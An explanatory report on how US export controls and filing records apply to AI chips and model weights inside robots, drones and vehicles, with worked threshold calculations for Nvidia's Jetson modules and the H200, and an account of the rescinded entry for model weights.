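# What export-control agencies can see of the chips and AI models inside robots, vehicles and drones

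## How export control and sanctions screening work, and what a shipped robot reveals

Export controls are laws that set which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, where they may go and who may have them. Governments first wrote them for weapons, but they now also cover computer chips and, in some places, AI models. Robots, drones and automated vehicles are embodied systems, meaning machines that sense and act in the physical world under the control of software. They run trained models on their own processors (onboard compute), so a single shipment can contain a machine, a chip and a model, each subject to a different rule.

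According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an item can come under export control in two ways. It may match a technical specification on a government list of military or dual-use goods (civilian goods with military applications). An unlisted item may also need a licence because of who the buyer is or what the buyer will do with it. Where export controls cover an AI model, they treat it as software or as "technology", the legal term for information needed to develop, produce or use a product.

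Sanctions forbid dealings with particular people, companies and governments, and sometimes with nearly a whole country, largely regardless of the product. A robot vacuum cleaner can go to most of the world without a licence, but an American firm may not sell one to a company under full blocking sanctions.

Unlike export rules, which protect a country's own technology, import rules keep foreign technology out, often for fear of spying or sabotage. Both require declarations, which are signed statements by a company to an authority about a product, its parts or its origin. The exporter declares that the goods may lawfully leave, and the importer declares what is arriving and where it came from. US customs wants importers to disclose more about their supply chains and opened a consultation on this in September 2026, as Thomson Reuters reported in *CBP signals major overhaul of import disclosure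 requirements* (2026). If that becomes a rule, customs could know more about the parts of a foreign robot entering the country than about those of an American robot leaving it.

### Who does what

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules on civilian and dual-use exports. It also keeps the Entity List of foreign parties. Exporting to them requires a licence, which BIS often refuses. The State Department controls weapons exports. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control administers sanctions and can license exceptions to them. US Customs and Border Protection works at the ports and can stop cargo. Under a new rule on rail exports, for example, it can put a shipment on hold or order the carrier not to load it (KPMG 2026). BIS also oversees some imports through its Office of Information and Communications Technology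 and Services, which can block technology with ties to countries that the US government calls foreign adversaries. The office's best-known rule covers Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars.

The agencies' responsibilities overlap. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the chip rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released in November 2026, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The electronic export record, the one document that most shipments generate, belongs to the Census Bureau, which needs it for trade statistics. The Census Bureau's *Foreign Trade Regulations (FTR)* (2025) also link its collection to enforcement by customs, BIS and the State Department.

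In the European Union, national authorities issue export licences under a common regulation, and the Council of the EU adopts sanctions. In China, the Ministry of Commerce licenses dual-use exports, and the customs administration checks them at the border.

### The parts of the machine that matter

The processor module is a circuit board with the chips that run the machine's AI. The model weights are a file of numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model behaves, and anyone who copies the file has the model. The maker uses the update channel to send new software, including new weights. Many machines also keep a link to remote servers, which may direct a whole fleet or run a larger model than the onboard chip could handle.

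Machines vary a good deal in how much computing they carry. In its *RFI Response* to BIS, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) described three types of robot. An industrial arm has a controller and a safety unit. A humanoid often has several high-performance computers, with dedicated AI chips. A mobile warehouse robot has a navigation computer, motor controllers and an interface to fleet-management software. But CSET found no standard bill of materials (the list of a product's parts and their suppliers) for any of these types, because each robot company puts together its own. An official who knows that a crate contains a warehouse robot therefore cannot tell from that which chip is inside.

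### A shipment, step by step

Suppose a company in Ohio sells ten warehouse robots to a distributor in Singapore for $40,000 each, within CSET's range of $15,000 to $80,000 for such machines. Each robot contains an AI module. The distributor will download the navigation model from the maker's server after the robots arrive.

The company first classifies the robots by looking for an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), the code that places an item on the US control list and determines which licence rules apply. Goods that match no entry fall into a residual category, EAR99. In this example, the module stays below the performance thresholds for advanced AI chips, and nothing else in the robot triggers a stricter entry.

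The company then checks the distributor, the freight forwarder, any end user it knows of and the intended use against the government's lists and rules. Classification, destination, recipient and use together determine whether the sale needs a licence, qualifies for a licence exception or requires no licence. The exporter has to work this out under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Export Clearance Requirements and Authorities*. For the Ohio robots, the result is "no licence required", so BIS has not approved the sale and may not know about it.

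A stronger module would change that, because since November 2026 advanced AI chips have needed a licence for Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) finds too high a risk of diversion to other buyers. Morrison Foerster's memo *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) notes an exclusion for recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent, if the exporter reports the transaction. The same robot could therefore need a licence if it went to a Singaporean distributor but not if it went to an American company's warehouse in Singapore.

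The last step is the electronic export record, called Electronic Export Information, which someone in the United States files through the Automated Export System. A record is usually required when the goods under one trade code are worth more than $2,500. Shipments that need a licence require a record whatever their value. So do listed items bound for China, Russia or Venezuela, with narrow exemptions. The carrier normally needs proof of filing before departure, but some approved companies may file up to five days afterwards if their goods are not sensitive.

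Under these thresholds, a spare AI module worth $900 could go to Singapore without a US export record if it needed no licence and met none of the other triggers. Most robots shipped to Canada have no US export record either, because the United States uses Canadian import data instead.

The company that files an export record is often not the one that made the product. In 2024, 19,978 filers submitted records for 278,207 exporters, or about fourteen exporters per filer, according to the Census Bureau's *2026 Supporting Statement A 0607-0152* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security holds the filer responsible for the truth and completeness of the record, but excuses a filer who reasonably relied on information from others. In a "routed" sale, where the foreign buyer appoints the US agent who handles the export, the buyer can take over the licensing decision in writing. The seller must then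 supply the ECCN, or enough technical detail to determine it, if the buyer asks, along with anything it knows would affect the decision. A freight agent may therefore file for a robot without ever having seen its parts list. The Census Bureau's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2025) estimates 16.8 million filings a year at three minutes each, which leaves little time to check a parts list.

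### What the export record contains

As of August 2026, the record had 28 mandatory fields, 16 conditional ones and 3 optional ones. The table groups all of them, following *Electronic Export Information data elements* in the eCFR, the US government's continuously updated edition of its regulations. It also shows what the Ohio company would enter.

| Subject | Mandatory fields | Conditional or optional fields | Entry for the ten robots |
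|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | US seller, with address of origin, tax number and contact; ultimate consignee; type of consignee; whether seller and consignee are related | Filing agent; intermediate consignee | The Ohio company; the Singapore distributor, type "Reseller" |
| Goods | Trade classification number; description; domestic or foreign origin; unit; quantity; shipping weight; value; hazardous-material flag | ECCN; second unit; second quantity; for used vehicles, the identification number, its type, the title number and the title state | Ten warehouse robots, domestic, about $400,000; probably flagged as hazardous because of lithium batteries |
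| Route | Export date; state of origin; destination country; transport method; carrier name; carrier code; port of export; in-bond code | Foreign-trade-zone identifier; foreign port of unlading; import entry number; booking or waybill number; seal number; container number | Ohio to Singapore, with ship and port |
| Legal authority | Licence or exemption code; export information code | Licence number; licence value; State Department data for defence articles | "No licence required" |
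| Filing | Shipment reference; line number; routed-sale flag; action code for the shipment; action code for the line; filing before or after departure | Number of an earlier filing that this one replaces | Administrative codes |

The rules behind these fields have changed little in 2026. The Census Bureau consolidated cross-references in March without changing any duty (Census Bureau, 2026) and made non-substantive corrections in May (Census Bureau, 2026). The chip rule of November 2026 amends ten parts of the federal regulations, but not the part that contains BIS's filing requirements.

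The exporter must describe the item in enough detail for an official to verify its trade classification. "Battery-powered warehouse robot" might well be enough, and the description would be the same if the robot had a different processor. The ECCN field may not help either. For a shipment to Singapore that needs no licence, the exporter must fill it in only if the item is on the control list for some reason beyond anti-terrorism, the mildest ground for control. For a shipment to China, the exporter must fill it in if the robot is on the list for any reason.

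One provision concerns the chip. It requires exporters to begin the description of certain goods with ".z", a reference to a paragraph of the control list, when the goods meet or exceed the performance thresholds for advanced AI chips. The requirement covers nine entries on the list, all in the categories for electronics, computers and information security. A robot gets the marker only if it falls under one of those entries. The marker shows an official that the goods reach the threshold, but not which chip they contain or how many.

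Regulators can require export records to include far more detail than this. For certain firearms that leave the country temporarily, BIS requires the manufacturer, model, calibre and serial number. Exporters of used vehicles must report the vehicle identification numbers, but exporters of new robots don't have to report any comparable details.

Automatic checks do not make up for how little export filings contain. The Census Bureau puts the error rate below 0.2 percent, but its system checks for invalid and impossible entries, and an entry can be possible and still wrong. For example, between January and August 2023 exporters reported about 77,000 shipments under Category XXI, a catch-all heading of the US munitions list. The Census Bureau then added a field for the number that the State Department issues when it confirms that an article belongs in that category. In the same months of 2025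 exporters reported three shipments. The system had evidently accepted tens of thousands of wrong entries, nearly all of the earlier total. The new field stopped them because exporters could fill it only from an official notice, and no such field exists for a chip or a model.

### Four questions about a machine

An agency can see a machine to the extent that it knows what is inside it, who made it, where it is and what it runs now. The record of the Ohio shipment describes the robot only as a whole machine. It has no field for the name, quantity, computing power or serial numbers of the AI chips, or for whether the robot left with a model installed. It does name a contact, whom the regulations define as the person who knows most about the shipment or the export controls on it. BIS can call that person, and exporters must keep their transaction records for five years. BIS may therefore be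 able to get the missing facts, but an official first needs a reason to pick this shipment out of 16.8 million filings.

The record lists the US seller, which may be a dealer rather than the manufacturer, and whether the goods are of domestic or foreign origin. A robot built in Ohio around a processor from Taiwan is recorded as domestic. The Census Bureau plans to add a country-of-origin field, which it first proposed in 2021, but only for foreign-origin goods. The field would therefore be blank for the Ohio robot, regardless of who designed its chip or trained its AI model.

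The destination fields record what the exporter knew on the day of export. If the exporter does not know the end user, the distributor counts as the ultimate consignee, even if the robots then sit in stock. The regulations recommend "special care" with exports to eight places, including Singapore, because US goods often pass through them on the way elsewhere. An exporter that knows of an onward destination has to name it. But if the distributor finds a buyer in Vietnam three months later, the original record remains correct. US law may still apply to the resale as a re-export, but it produces no new US export record.

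The export record contains nothing about what the robots run now. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts electronic exports from filing, so neither the distributor's download of the navigation model nor any later update leaves an entry. If the maker had installed the model in Ohio, the weights would have crossed the border inside the crate, but the filing would still have had no field for declaring them. A transfer of weights can need a licence even when it is exempt from filing, although the rule of November 2026 removed the control-list entry for AI model weights. SIPRI considers such intangible transfers much less visible to authorities than physical ones. Enforcement then depends on investigation, including audits that use digital forensics, and some of the companies and researchers involved may not realise that they are exporters.

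## When a chip inside a machine is a controlled item

The ten Ohio robots needed no licence because their AI module stayed below the performance thresholds for advanced AI chips. Those thresholds are in ECCN 3A090, the control-list entry for advanced integrated circuits, and an exporter can apply them with simple arithmetic and the manufacturer's data sheet. It is harder to say how the controls apply to a chip above the thresholds once it is installed in a robot or a car.

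### The thresholds

BIS measures a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP). The formula is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is most of what a neural network does. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the "TOPS" or "FLOPS" figure on the data sheet. The bit length is that of the longer number being multiplied. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion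 on 16-bit numbers. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

BIS takes the peak rate to be the highest value the manufacturer claims in its literature, so running the chip slowly to save a robot's battery does not lower it. The exporter adds up the TPP of all the processing units on one chip, but not of all the chips in one machine, so a humanoid with two processors at a TPP of 4,000 each contains no chip above 4,800.

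The second measure is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The area is measured in square millimetres and covers the logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional type found in advanced chips. Density matters because a designer could otherwise split one powerful chip into several small ones, each below the TPP limit.

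| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| .a, first test | 4,800 or more | Any |
| .a, second test | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| .b, first test | 2,400 or more, below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, below 5.92 |
| .b, second test | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, below 5.92 |

The rule of November 2026 withdrew a worldwide licence requirement that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had never enforced. Chips above the thresholds now need a licence for three groups of countries, which include China, Russia and much of the Middle East, and for the five countries with a high risk of diversion. Neither BIS's summary of the rule nor Morrison Foerster's list of its changes includes new thresholds. According to BIS, advanced chips also need a licence if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Shipments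 to a Chinese robot maker's factory in Hungary would fall under that requirement.

The most important provision for robots is a note to the entry, which excludes chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres from both paragraphs unless their TPP reaches 4,800. An exporter of such chips therefore needs to check only their TPP, not their density. The note contains no technical test for "designed or marketed", so whether a chip counts as a data-centre chip depends on what its maker intended and how the maker advertises it.

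A robot chip above the 4,800 threshold may not need an individual licence, because two licence exceptions are open to such chips. Notified Advanced Computing requires the exporter to tell BIS about the transaction beforehand, while Advanced Computing Authorized requires no notice. Neither covers exports to embargoed and sanctioned countries such as Russia and Iran, according to the Federal Register (2024). A robot chip above the threshold could therefore reach some buyers in China, but BIS would learn of the sale in advance, which it does not for a chip just below it.

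### Jetson Thor and the H200

Nvidia's Jetson modules are small computers for robots, drones and smart cameras. The strongest, the Jetson Thor T5000, performs 1,035 trillion dense four-bit operations per second, according to Nvidia. Multiplying by four gives a TPP of 4,140, about 14 percent below the threshold. Nvidia advertises 2,070 trillion operations, but that figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. BIS counts only dense calculations, in which no multiplications are skipped. An official who used the advertised figure would get a TPP of 8,280 and wrongly classify the module as far above the threshold.

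BIS licenses the H200, a data-centre chip, for China under conditions that include a laboratory check of every shipment (Federal Register, 2026). The chip's dense throughput is 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, and multiplying 1,979 by the eight-bit length gives a TPP of 15,832. The table applies the same calculation to Nvidia's published figures for older and smaller Jetson modules.

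| Product | Dense operations per second | Bit length | TPP | Share of 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Nano | 0.472 trillion | 16 | 7.6 | 0.2% |
| Jetson Orin Nano Super | 33 trillion | 8 | 264 | 5.5% |
| Jetson AGX Orin, 64 GB | 137.5 trillion | 8 | 1,100 | 23% |
| Jetson Thor T5000 | 1,035 trillion | 4 | 4,140 | 86% |
| H200 | 1,979 trillion | 8 | 15,832 | 330% |

A successor to Thor only 16 percent faster would cross the threshold, whatever its maker designed it for. Thor itself stays outside 3A090 only because Nvidia does not sell it for data centres. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,140 falls outside both paragraphs only if its density is below 1.6, which would require a die area of more than 2,588 square millimetres. The H200's processor die measures 814. So if Nvidia marketed the same chip for servers, exporting it to China would almost certainly require a licence. An inspector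 could not tell the server version from the current one by examining the chip, because the two would be physically identical.

Measured by TPP, 3.8 Thor modules equal one H200, one of the chips at the centre of US policy. A crate of four robots with one module each therefore holds more TPP than an H200, but this comparison is a poor guide to what anyone could do with the modules.

TPP does not account for memory. Nvidia's specifications give the H200 a memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second, against 273 gigabytes per second for Thor, so it takes 18 Thor modules to match the bandwidth of one H200. This matters for large language models because the chip has to read essentially all the weights from memory to produce each new word for a single user. With 70 gigabytes of weights, Thor could do this at most about four times a second and the H200 nearly seventy times. BIS controls high-bandwidth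 memory as a separate product in paragraph 3A090.c, which excludes memory packaged with a chip whose main function is processing.

TPP also leaves out interconnect, the links through which chips exchange data when they work on one model together. An H200 can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with other chips, while Thor's four Ethernet links together carry about 25, counted the same way. BIS included a test for such links in the first version of 3A090 in October 2022 and dropped the test a year later, when it simplified the entry.

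Combining many robot modules is therefore a poor way to train a large model. But the H200 draws up to 700 watts, far too much for a small drone, while Thor draws 40 to 130 watts and the smaller modules far less. A drone that has to recognise a vehicle from the air needs a light module with modest computing power, and TPP does not take weight into account.

BIS treats computing power differently when it sits in one place. Under its new data-centre control, Morrison Foerster explains, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. That is about 758 H200s, and facilities that work as a unified whole count together. A fleet of 2,900 robots with Thor modules would have the same total, but nobody has to add up the TPP of a fleet, because the control covers only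 chips and computers already above the 3A090 thresholds, and only in data centres.

### From the chip to the machine

A controlled chip stays controlled when an exporter puts it on a circuit board. ECCN 4A090 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain a chip above the 3A090 limits. A processor module or a car's central computer, shipped on its own, would fall under this entry if its chip exceeded those limits.

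Some goods with such chips already belong to other entries, for instance because they encrypt data. BIS created the ".z" paragraphs, which the marker in the export record refers to, for these goods. Nine entries have one: 3A001 for electronics, 4A003, 4A004 and 4A005 for computers and related systems, and 5A002, 5A004, 5A992, 5D002 and 5D992 for information-security products and software. A server that encrypts data and contains an H200 might be a 5A002.z item. If the chip falls under the exclusion for products outside data centres, neither the ".z" paragraphs nor 4A090 applies to the goods that contain it.

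No entry for robots, drones or vehicles has a ".z" paragraph. The control list covers certain robots (2B007) and drones (9A012) based on properties such as resistance to radiation or the ability to fly beyond the operator's sight. A drone can therefore need a licence under 9A012, but its AI chip does not affect that classification.

In October 2022, BIS applied the chip controls to any other item on the control list that met or exceeded the same performance parameters. Companies complained that this rule was too broad and too complex, and a year later BIS replaced it with the nine named entries. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* explains that the change was meant to keep the controls "as focused as possible". Under the 2022 wording, BIS could have argued that a robot on the control list that contained a controlled chip was subject to the chip rules. That argument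 is much weaker now because the nine entries don't include robots.

More recent guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security fits this reading. *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) defines advanced computing items as 3A090, 4A090 and the related ".z" items. The guidance it explains covers the strongest chips and "all other advanced computing items" that contain them, which is a narrower group than all other goods that contain them.

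Part 770 of the export regulations contains an old general principle that exporters classify an assembled machine as a whole. The machine's normal and usual parts do not need their own licence unless the company installed them to get round the rules.

These texts suggest that a robot or car does not become a controlled item merely because it contains a controlled chip. It would be one if the whole machine fitted 4A090 or an entry with a ".z" paragraph, but the boundaries are not entirely clear. An autonomous robot encrypts its radio link and does a lot of data processing, so an exporter might have to consider the information-security entries. The rules also do not define when a computer with wheels becomes a vehicle. A careful company with such a product would ask BIS for a ruling. A company that decided for itself that its product was a vehicle would file a record without the ".z" marker,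 and an official who saw "delivery robot" in the description would have little reason to doubt it.

### Machines made abroad

Under the *de minimis* (minimum-content) rule, a foreign-made machine is subject to US export rules if controlled American content makes up more than 25 percent of its value, or more than 10 percent if the machine is going to Iran or a few other destinations. American content counts as controlled only if it would itself need a licence for that destination.

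Suppose a Korean company installs a $5,000 American module, above the TPP threshold, in a robot that sells for $40,000. The module makes up 12.5 percent of the price, so under this rule US law would not cover a sale to China but would cover one to Iran. If the same module went into a robot that sold for $15,000, the bottom of CSET's range for mobile warehouse robots, the share would be 33 percent and US law would cover the sale to China too. A Thor module would not count toward the share in a sale to an ordinary Chinese buyer, because it needs no licence for that sale. The Korean company does this calculation itself, and if the robot is below the limit, it doesn't have to file anything with the United States.

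A second rule, the foreign direct product rule, covers certain foreign goods made with American technology or software, even if they contain no American parts. Nearly all advanced chips are made with such technology or software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *AI Diffusion Rule*, from January 2025, restates the version for advanced computing, which lists the 3A090 and 4A090 items, their associated technology, and other integrated circuits, computers and electronic assemblies. BIS withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026 but kept the worldwide reach of this part. A Taiwanese-made chip above the threshold therefore remains subject to US law on its way to a robot factory in Korea. Once the chip is inside the robot, the issue is again how to classify the whole machine.

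BIS has a stricter rule for data centres, but no equivalent for chips that go into robots. Morrison Foerster describes the data-centre control as "see-through" because it applies to covered American items even when they are part of a foreign product, whatever their share of its value.

### Who classifies the module

The manufacturer usually works out the classification, and its customers copy it. NVIDIA (2025) gives ECCN 4A994.L for the DRIVE AGX Thor developer kit, a car computer built on the same chip design as Jetson Thor. The code is one line in a 27-page compliance document, mostly about radio interference, electrical safety and hazardous substances, and has no TPP calculation next to it. The document also gives the trade code 8471.50, for computer processing units, so an export record would list the kit as a computer. If the same computer were exported inside a finished car, the record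 would list only the car.

4A994 is a low-level entry for computers not covered by stricter entries, and its paragraph .l covers those whose chips have at least fairly modest AI performance. Nvidia classifies an industrial Jetson module under 5A992.c, which covers mass-market products with encryption. That code doesn't indicate the module's AI performance, except that a chip above the threshold would have put the module under 5A992.z.

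BIS controls both entries only on anti-terrorism grounds, so most sales need no licence. The table compares them with the H200.

| Destination | 4A994.l or 5A992.c module | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| China, civilian buyer | No licence | Licence |
| China, known military buyer or use | Licence | Licence |
| Russia | Licence, with narrow exceptions | Licence |
| Singapore | No licence | Licence, unless the recipient is a US company or its subsidiary and the exporter reports the sale |
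| Germany | No licence | No licence, unless the recipient belongs to a company from China or another arms-embargoed country |

Separate rules apply to buyers on the Entity List and to embargoed countries such as Iran. For other buyers in China, the need for a licence depends on whether the exporter knows of a military buyer or use. An exporter selling modules to a Shenzhen distributor that supplies hobbyists, farms and drone makers has little information about who will end up with them or how they will be used.

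Nvidia describes the export codes on its classification page as its own, does not guarantee that they are correct, and makes users responsible for complying with the law. The page includes BIS rulings where they exist. If there is no ruling for a chip, a robot maker that copies Nvidia's code into its export records may be using a code that no official has examined.

BIS is less trusting earlier in the supply chain. When a foundry (a factory that makes chips for other companies) or a packaging company exports an advanced logic chip, BIS presumes that it is a data-centre chip under 3A090.a. The foundry can rebut this with a data sheet or attestation from a designer whom BIS treats as approved or authorised. Authorised designers must also supply information that the foundry passes on to BIS. A foundry that packages the chip itself outside China and other arms-embargoed places can instead attest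 that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. An approved packaging company can make the same attestation. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

A company can estimate a chip's transistor count by multiplying the die area by the number of transistors that the manufacturing process fits into a square millimetre. This tends to overstate the count, so a company with a borderline chip may use the design file instead. An assurance from the end user is not enough.

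This is probably the most reliable information about a chip that the system produces, because the foundry made the chip and can measure it. The November 2026 rule also narrowed the ways designers from countries subject to the chip licence requirement can escape the presumption. This affects Chinese robot-chip designers that manufacture in Taiwan, because their chips are initially presumed to be data-centre chips even if they are meant for vacuum cleaners. But the presumption applies only to foundries and packaging companies. By the time a module reaches a robot maker, its classification depends on data sheets again.

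### The proposal to control Jetson modules

In late November 2026, US officials were considering tighter export rules for Nvidia's Jetson modules, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Weighs New Export Controls on Nvidia's Jetson Robotics Chips* (2026). The article identifies neither the officials nor an original source, so it is weak evidence of the government's intentions. Officials had not decided which models to cover, if any, but the Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin were among the candidates. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify on export controls before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, but the committee's notice did not list the Jetson proposal as a topic.

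If the report is right, the choice of models is surprising, because these are the weak ones. BIS would have to cut the TPP threshold from 4,800 to 1,100 to cover the Jetson AGX Orin, and to 264 to cover the Orin Nano Super. Apple advertises 35 trillion operations per second for the AI unit in the iPhone 15 Pro. If those are eight-bit operations, the phone has a TPP of 280, which is above the 264 threshold. The original Jetson Nano is weaker still, with a TPP of 7.6. Lowering the general threshold is therefore not a practical way to control these modules. BIS would instead have to define robotics modules as a category, name products, or require licences for particular buyers and uses.

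The case for control is that military machines need little computing power. A drone only has to run a small model that finds a target in a camera image, if possible after jamming has cut its radio link. This takes less computing power than training a model or serving thousands of users. Ukrainian military intelligence has reported Jetson Orin modules in Russian attack drones, even though exporting them to Russia requires a licence. A threshold meant for data centres will not catch such modules, even if the government strongly objects to this use.

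The line between civilian and military buyers is also unclear in China. *輝達與宇樹合造機器人 分析：美管制或再升級* (2026), an article in 台灣大紀元, reports that the humanoid robot maker Unitree has worked with Nvidia on robotics and is on the US government's list of Chinese military companies. The newspaper is the Taiwanese edition of the Epoch Times and strongly opposes the Chinese government, but the listing is an official act. Being listed does not by itself mean that exports to Unitree need a licence, though it makes it awkward for the US government to treat Unitree as an ordinary robot company.

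The first argument against control is the number of transactions it would cover. Nvidia said in 2025 that its Jetson platform and robotics software had attracted more than two million developers. For comparison, BIS expected its January 2025 rule on foundries and chip designers to add 375 licence applications a year. Companies had already objected to the first chip controls on these grounds. One told BIS that the 2022 rule affected tens of millions of components, programs and other items, each of which needed marking, analysis or other handling. Another warned that smaller firms would either miss the rules or stop lawful trade out of caution. These objections were to a rule about high-end chips and related goods, and they apply more strongly to a module that students buy.

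Most uses are civilian. Nvidia named Caterpillar and Medtronic among the early adopters of Jetson Thor, and the cheaper modules go into cameras, farm equipment and university projects. A licence officer would see thousands of harmless licence applications for each dangerous one, and many of the dangerous ones would name a harmless buyer.

Of the objections to controls, substitution has the least settled evidence. A member of Congress passed on a company's warning that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by the 2022 rule. BIS replied that it shared the concern about controls that put American companies at a disadvantage. China's Horizon Robotics advertises 560 trillion operations per second for its strongest car chip, about twice Nvidia's headline figure for the AGX Orin. But throughput is only one reason customers stay with a supplier. EconoTimes notes that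 a robot maker that left Nvidia's Jetson would have to revise its software, optimise its models again and test the result, and that Chinese alternatives may perform less well. This suggests that a control would set Chinese robot makers back for a while, but would also give them a reason to switch permanently. Switching would be easier for a company whose drones do one narrow task than for one that builds humanoids, because it has less software to rewrite.

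Buyers have also had time to stockpile, which further weakens the case for a control. BIS argued in 2023 that a six-month delay to its first chip controls would have let Chinese buyers stockpile. Jetson modules are small, easy to store and have been on open sale for years. A control could slow the supply of new modules but would not affect those already in warehouses.

A broad licence requirement for Orin-class modules looks hard to justify, though there is a better case for a narrower one for drone makers and military suppliers. Under either, a buyer who could not get a Jetson module could order a finished machine with one inside, because the exporter would classify the machine rather than the module. To prevent this, BIS would also have to write a ".z" paragraph for robots and drones, or something like it.

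## When an AI model inside a machine is a controlled item

An exporter can compare the figure on a chip's data sheet with a control threshold. From January 2025 to November 2026 the US control list contained a comparable threshold for AI models, although BIS never enforced it. Without that threshold, an exporter has to work out whether rules written mostly for blueprints and ordinary programs apply to a file of model weights.

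### Software, technology or neither

The letter in an ECCN gives the type of item, with D for software and E for technology. BIS chose E when it listed model weights. This matters to a robot maker with foreign staff, because releasing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer executes. The company may therefore need a licence before a Chinese engineer in Ohio can open the file containing a controlled model's weights if the weights are technology, but not if they are object code. According to the essay, access to weights is probably a release of technology, and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein also regards weights as the technology itself.

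Whether an AI model is controlled usually depends on the machine it serves. According to SIPRI, software needs a licence under the multilateral lists if a list names it, or if its developer "specially designed or modified" it for the development, production or use of a listed item. Technology needs a licence only if it is "required" to reach the performance that put the item on the list. A navigation model written for a listed long-range drone could therefore need a licence as software for that drone, while a similar model for an unlisted warehouse robot would not. Basic learning algorithms usually fail the "required" test because they have so many uses, even when the finished model passes it.

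The legal definition of technology already includes "models", alongside blueprints and diagrams, and SIPRI thinks it could conceivably cover trained AI models. But Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the word has been in the US definition since at least 1996, well before anyone had today's AI models in mind. A more serious difficulty is that technology has to be required for a particular controlled item, which is hard to name for a general-purpose model that can write poems, debug software and plan a robot's route.

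Weights that anyone can download are mostly outside these rules. US export regulations do not apply to published software and technology, which broadly means anything the public can obtain and pass on without restriction. This exemption is stronger than a licence exception because the item is no longer "subject to" the regulations, so the control list, the destination rules and most end-use rules all stop applying. The reason is partly practical, since a licence requirement can't keep a file from a buyer who can already download it. The Harvard essay also connects the exemption with US constitutional protection of free speech.

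A model may be called open-weight without being "published" in the legal sense, for example if its developer gives the file only to registered customers or forbids them to pass it on. A robot maker that installs a model described as open-weight should read the release terms before assuming that the exemption applies.

### The entry for model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 introduced ECCN 4E091, which covered closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if they were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS used training compute as a stand-in for a model's ability, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The law firm estimated that the threshold was roughly double the compute used to train the most advanced models of the time, so the entry initially covered no existing model.

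Entry 4E091 did not cover open-weight models. It also left out any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open model, so the effective threshold would have risen as open models improved. If a company trained an open model further and kept the new weights closed, the entry covered them only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the total, whichever was higher.

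The licence requirement applied worldwide. BIS offered an exception for companies from the United States and 18 allied countries and intended to refuse most other applications. To use the exception, the exporter had to ensure that the recipient would store the weights in a facility that met set standards for cybersecurity and staff vetting. BIS evidently had data centres in mind, and a robot driving around a customer's warehouse would very probably not have qualified as a secure facility. No other licence exception was available. The rule also covered foreign models above the threshold if their developers had trained them on chips under American export controls.

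Companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reported that Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had told enforcement officials not to enforce it. But the text stayed in the regulations, and the law firm Pillsbury said companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. According to Morrison Foerster, 4E091 remained until the rule of 19 November 2026 removed it.

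### How close robot models come to the threshold

Enforcing 4E091 would have made almost no difference to the models that robots carry. OpenVLA, which researchers at Stanford and other institutions released in 2024, turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. Training it on robot data took about 21,500 hours of work by Nvidia A100 chips. An A100 performs at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives an upper limit:

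21,500 hours × 3,600 seconds × 312 trillion = 2.4 × 10²² operations

OpenVLA builds on Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters that Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that training took about 8.4 × 10²² operations. Nvidia's GR00T N1, a 2025 model for humanoid robots, took about 50,000 chip-hours to train on H100s.

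| Training | Estimated operations | Factor below 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, robot data only | At most 2.4 × 10²² | 4,100 |
| OpenVLA, with Llama 2 | About 1.1 × 10²³ | 930 |
| GR00T N1, without its underlying language model | At most 1.8 × 10²³ | 560 |

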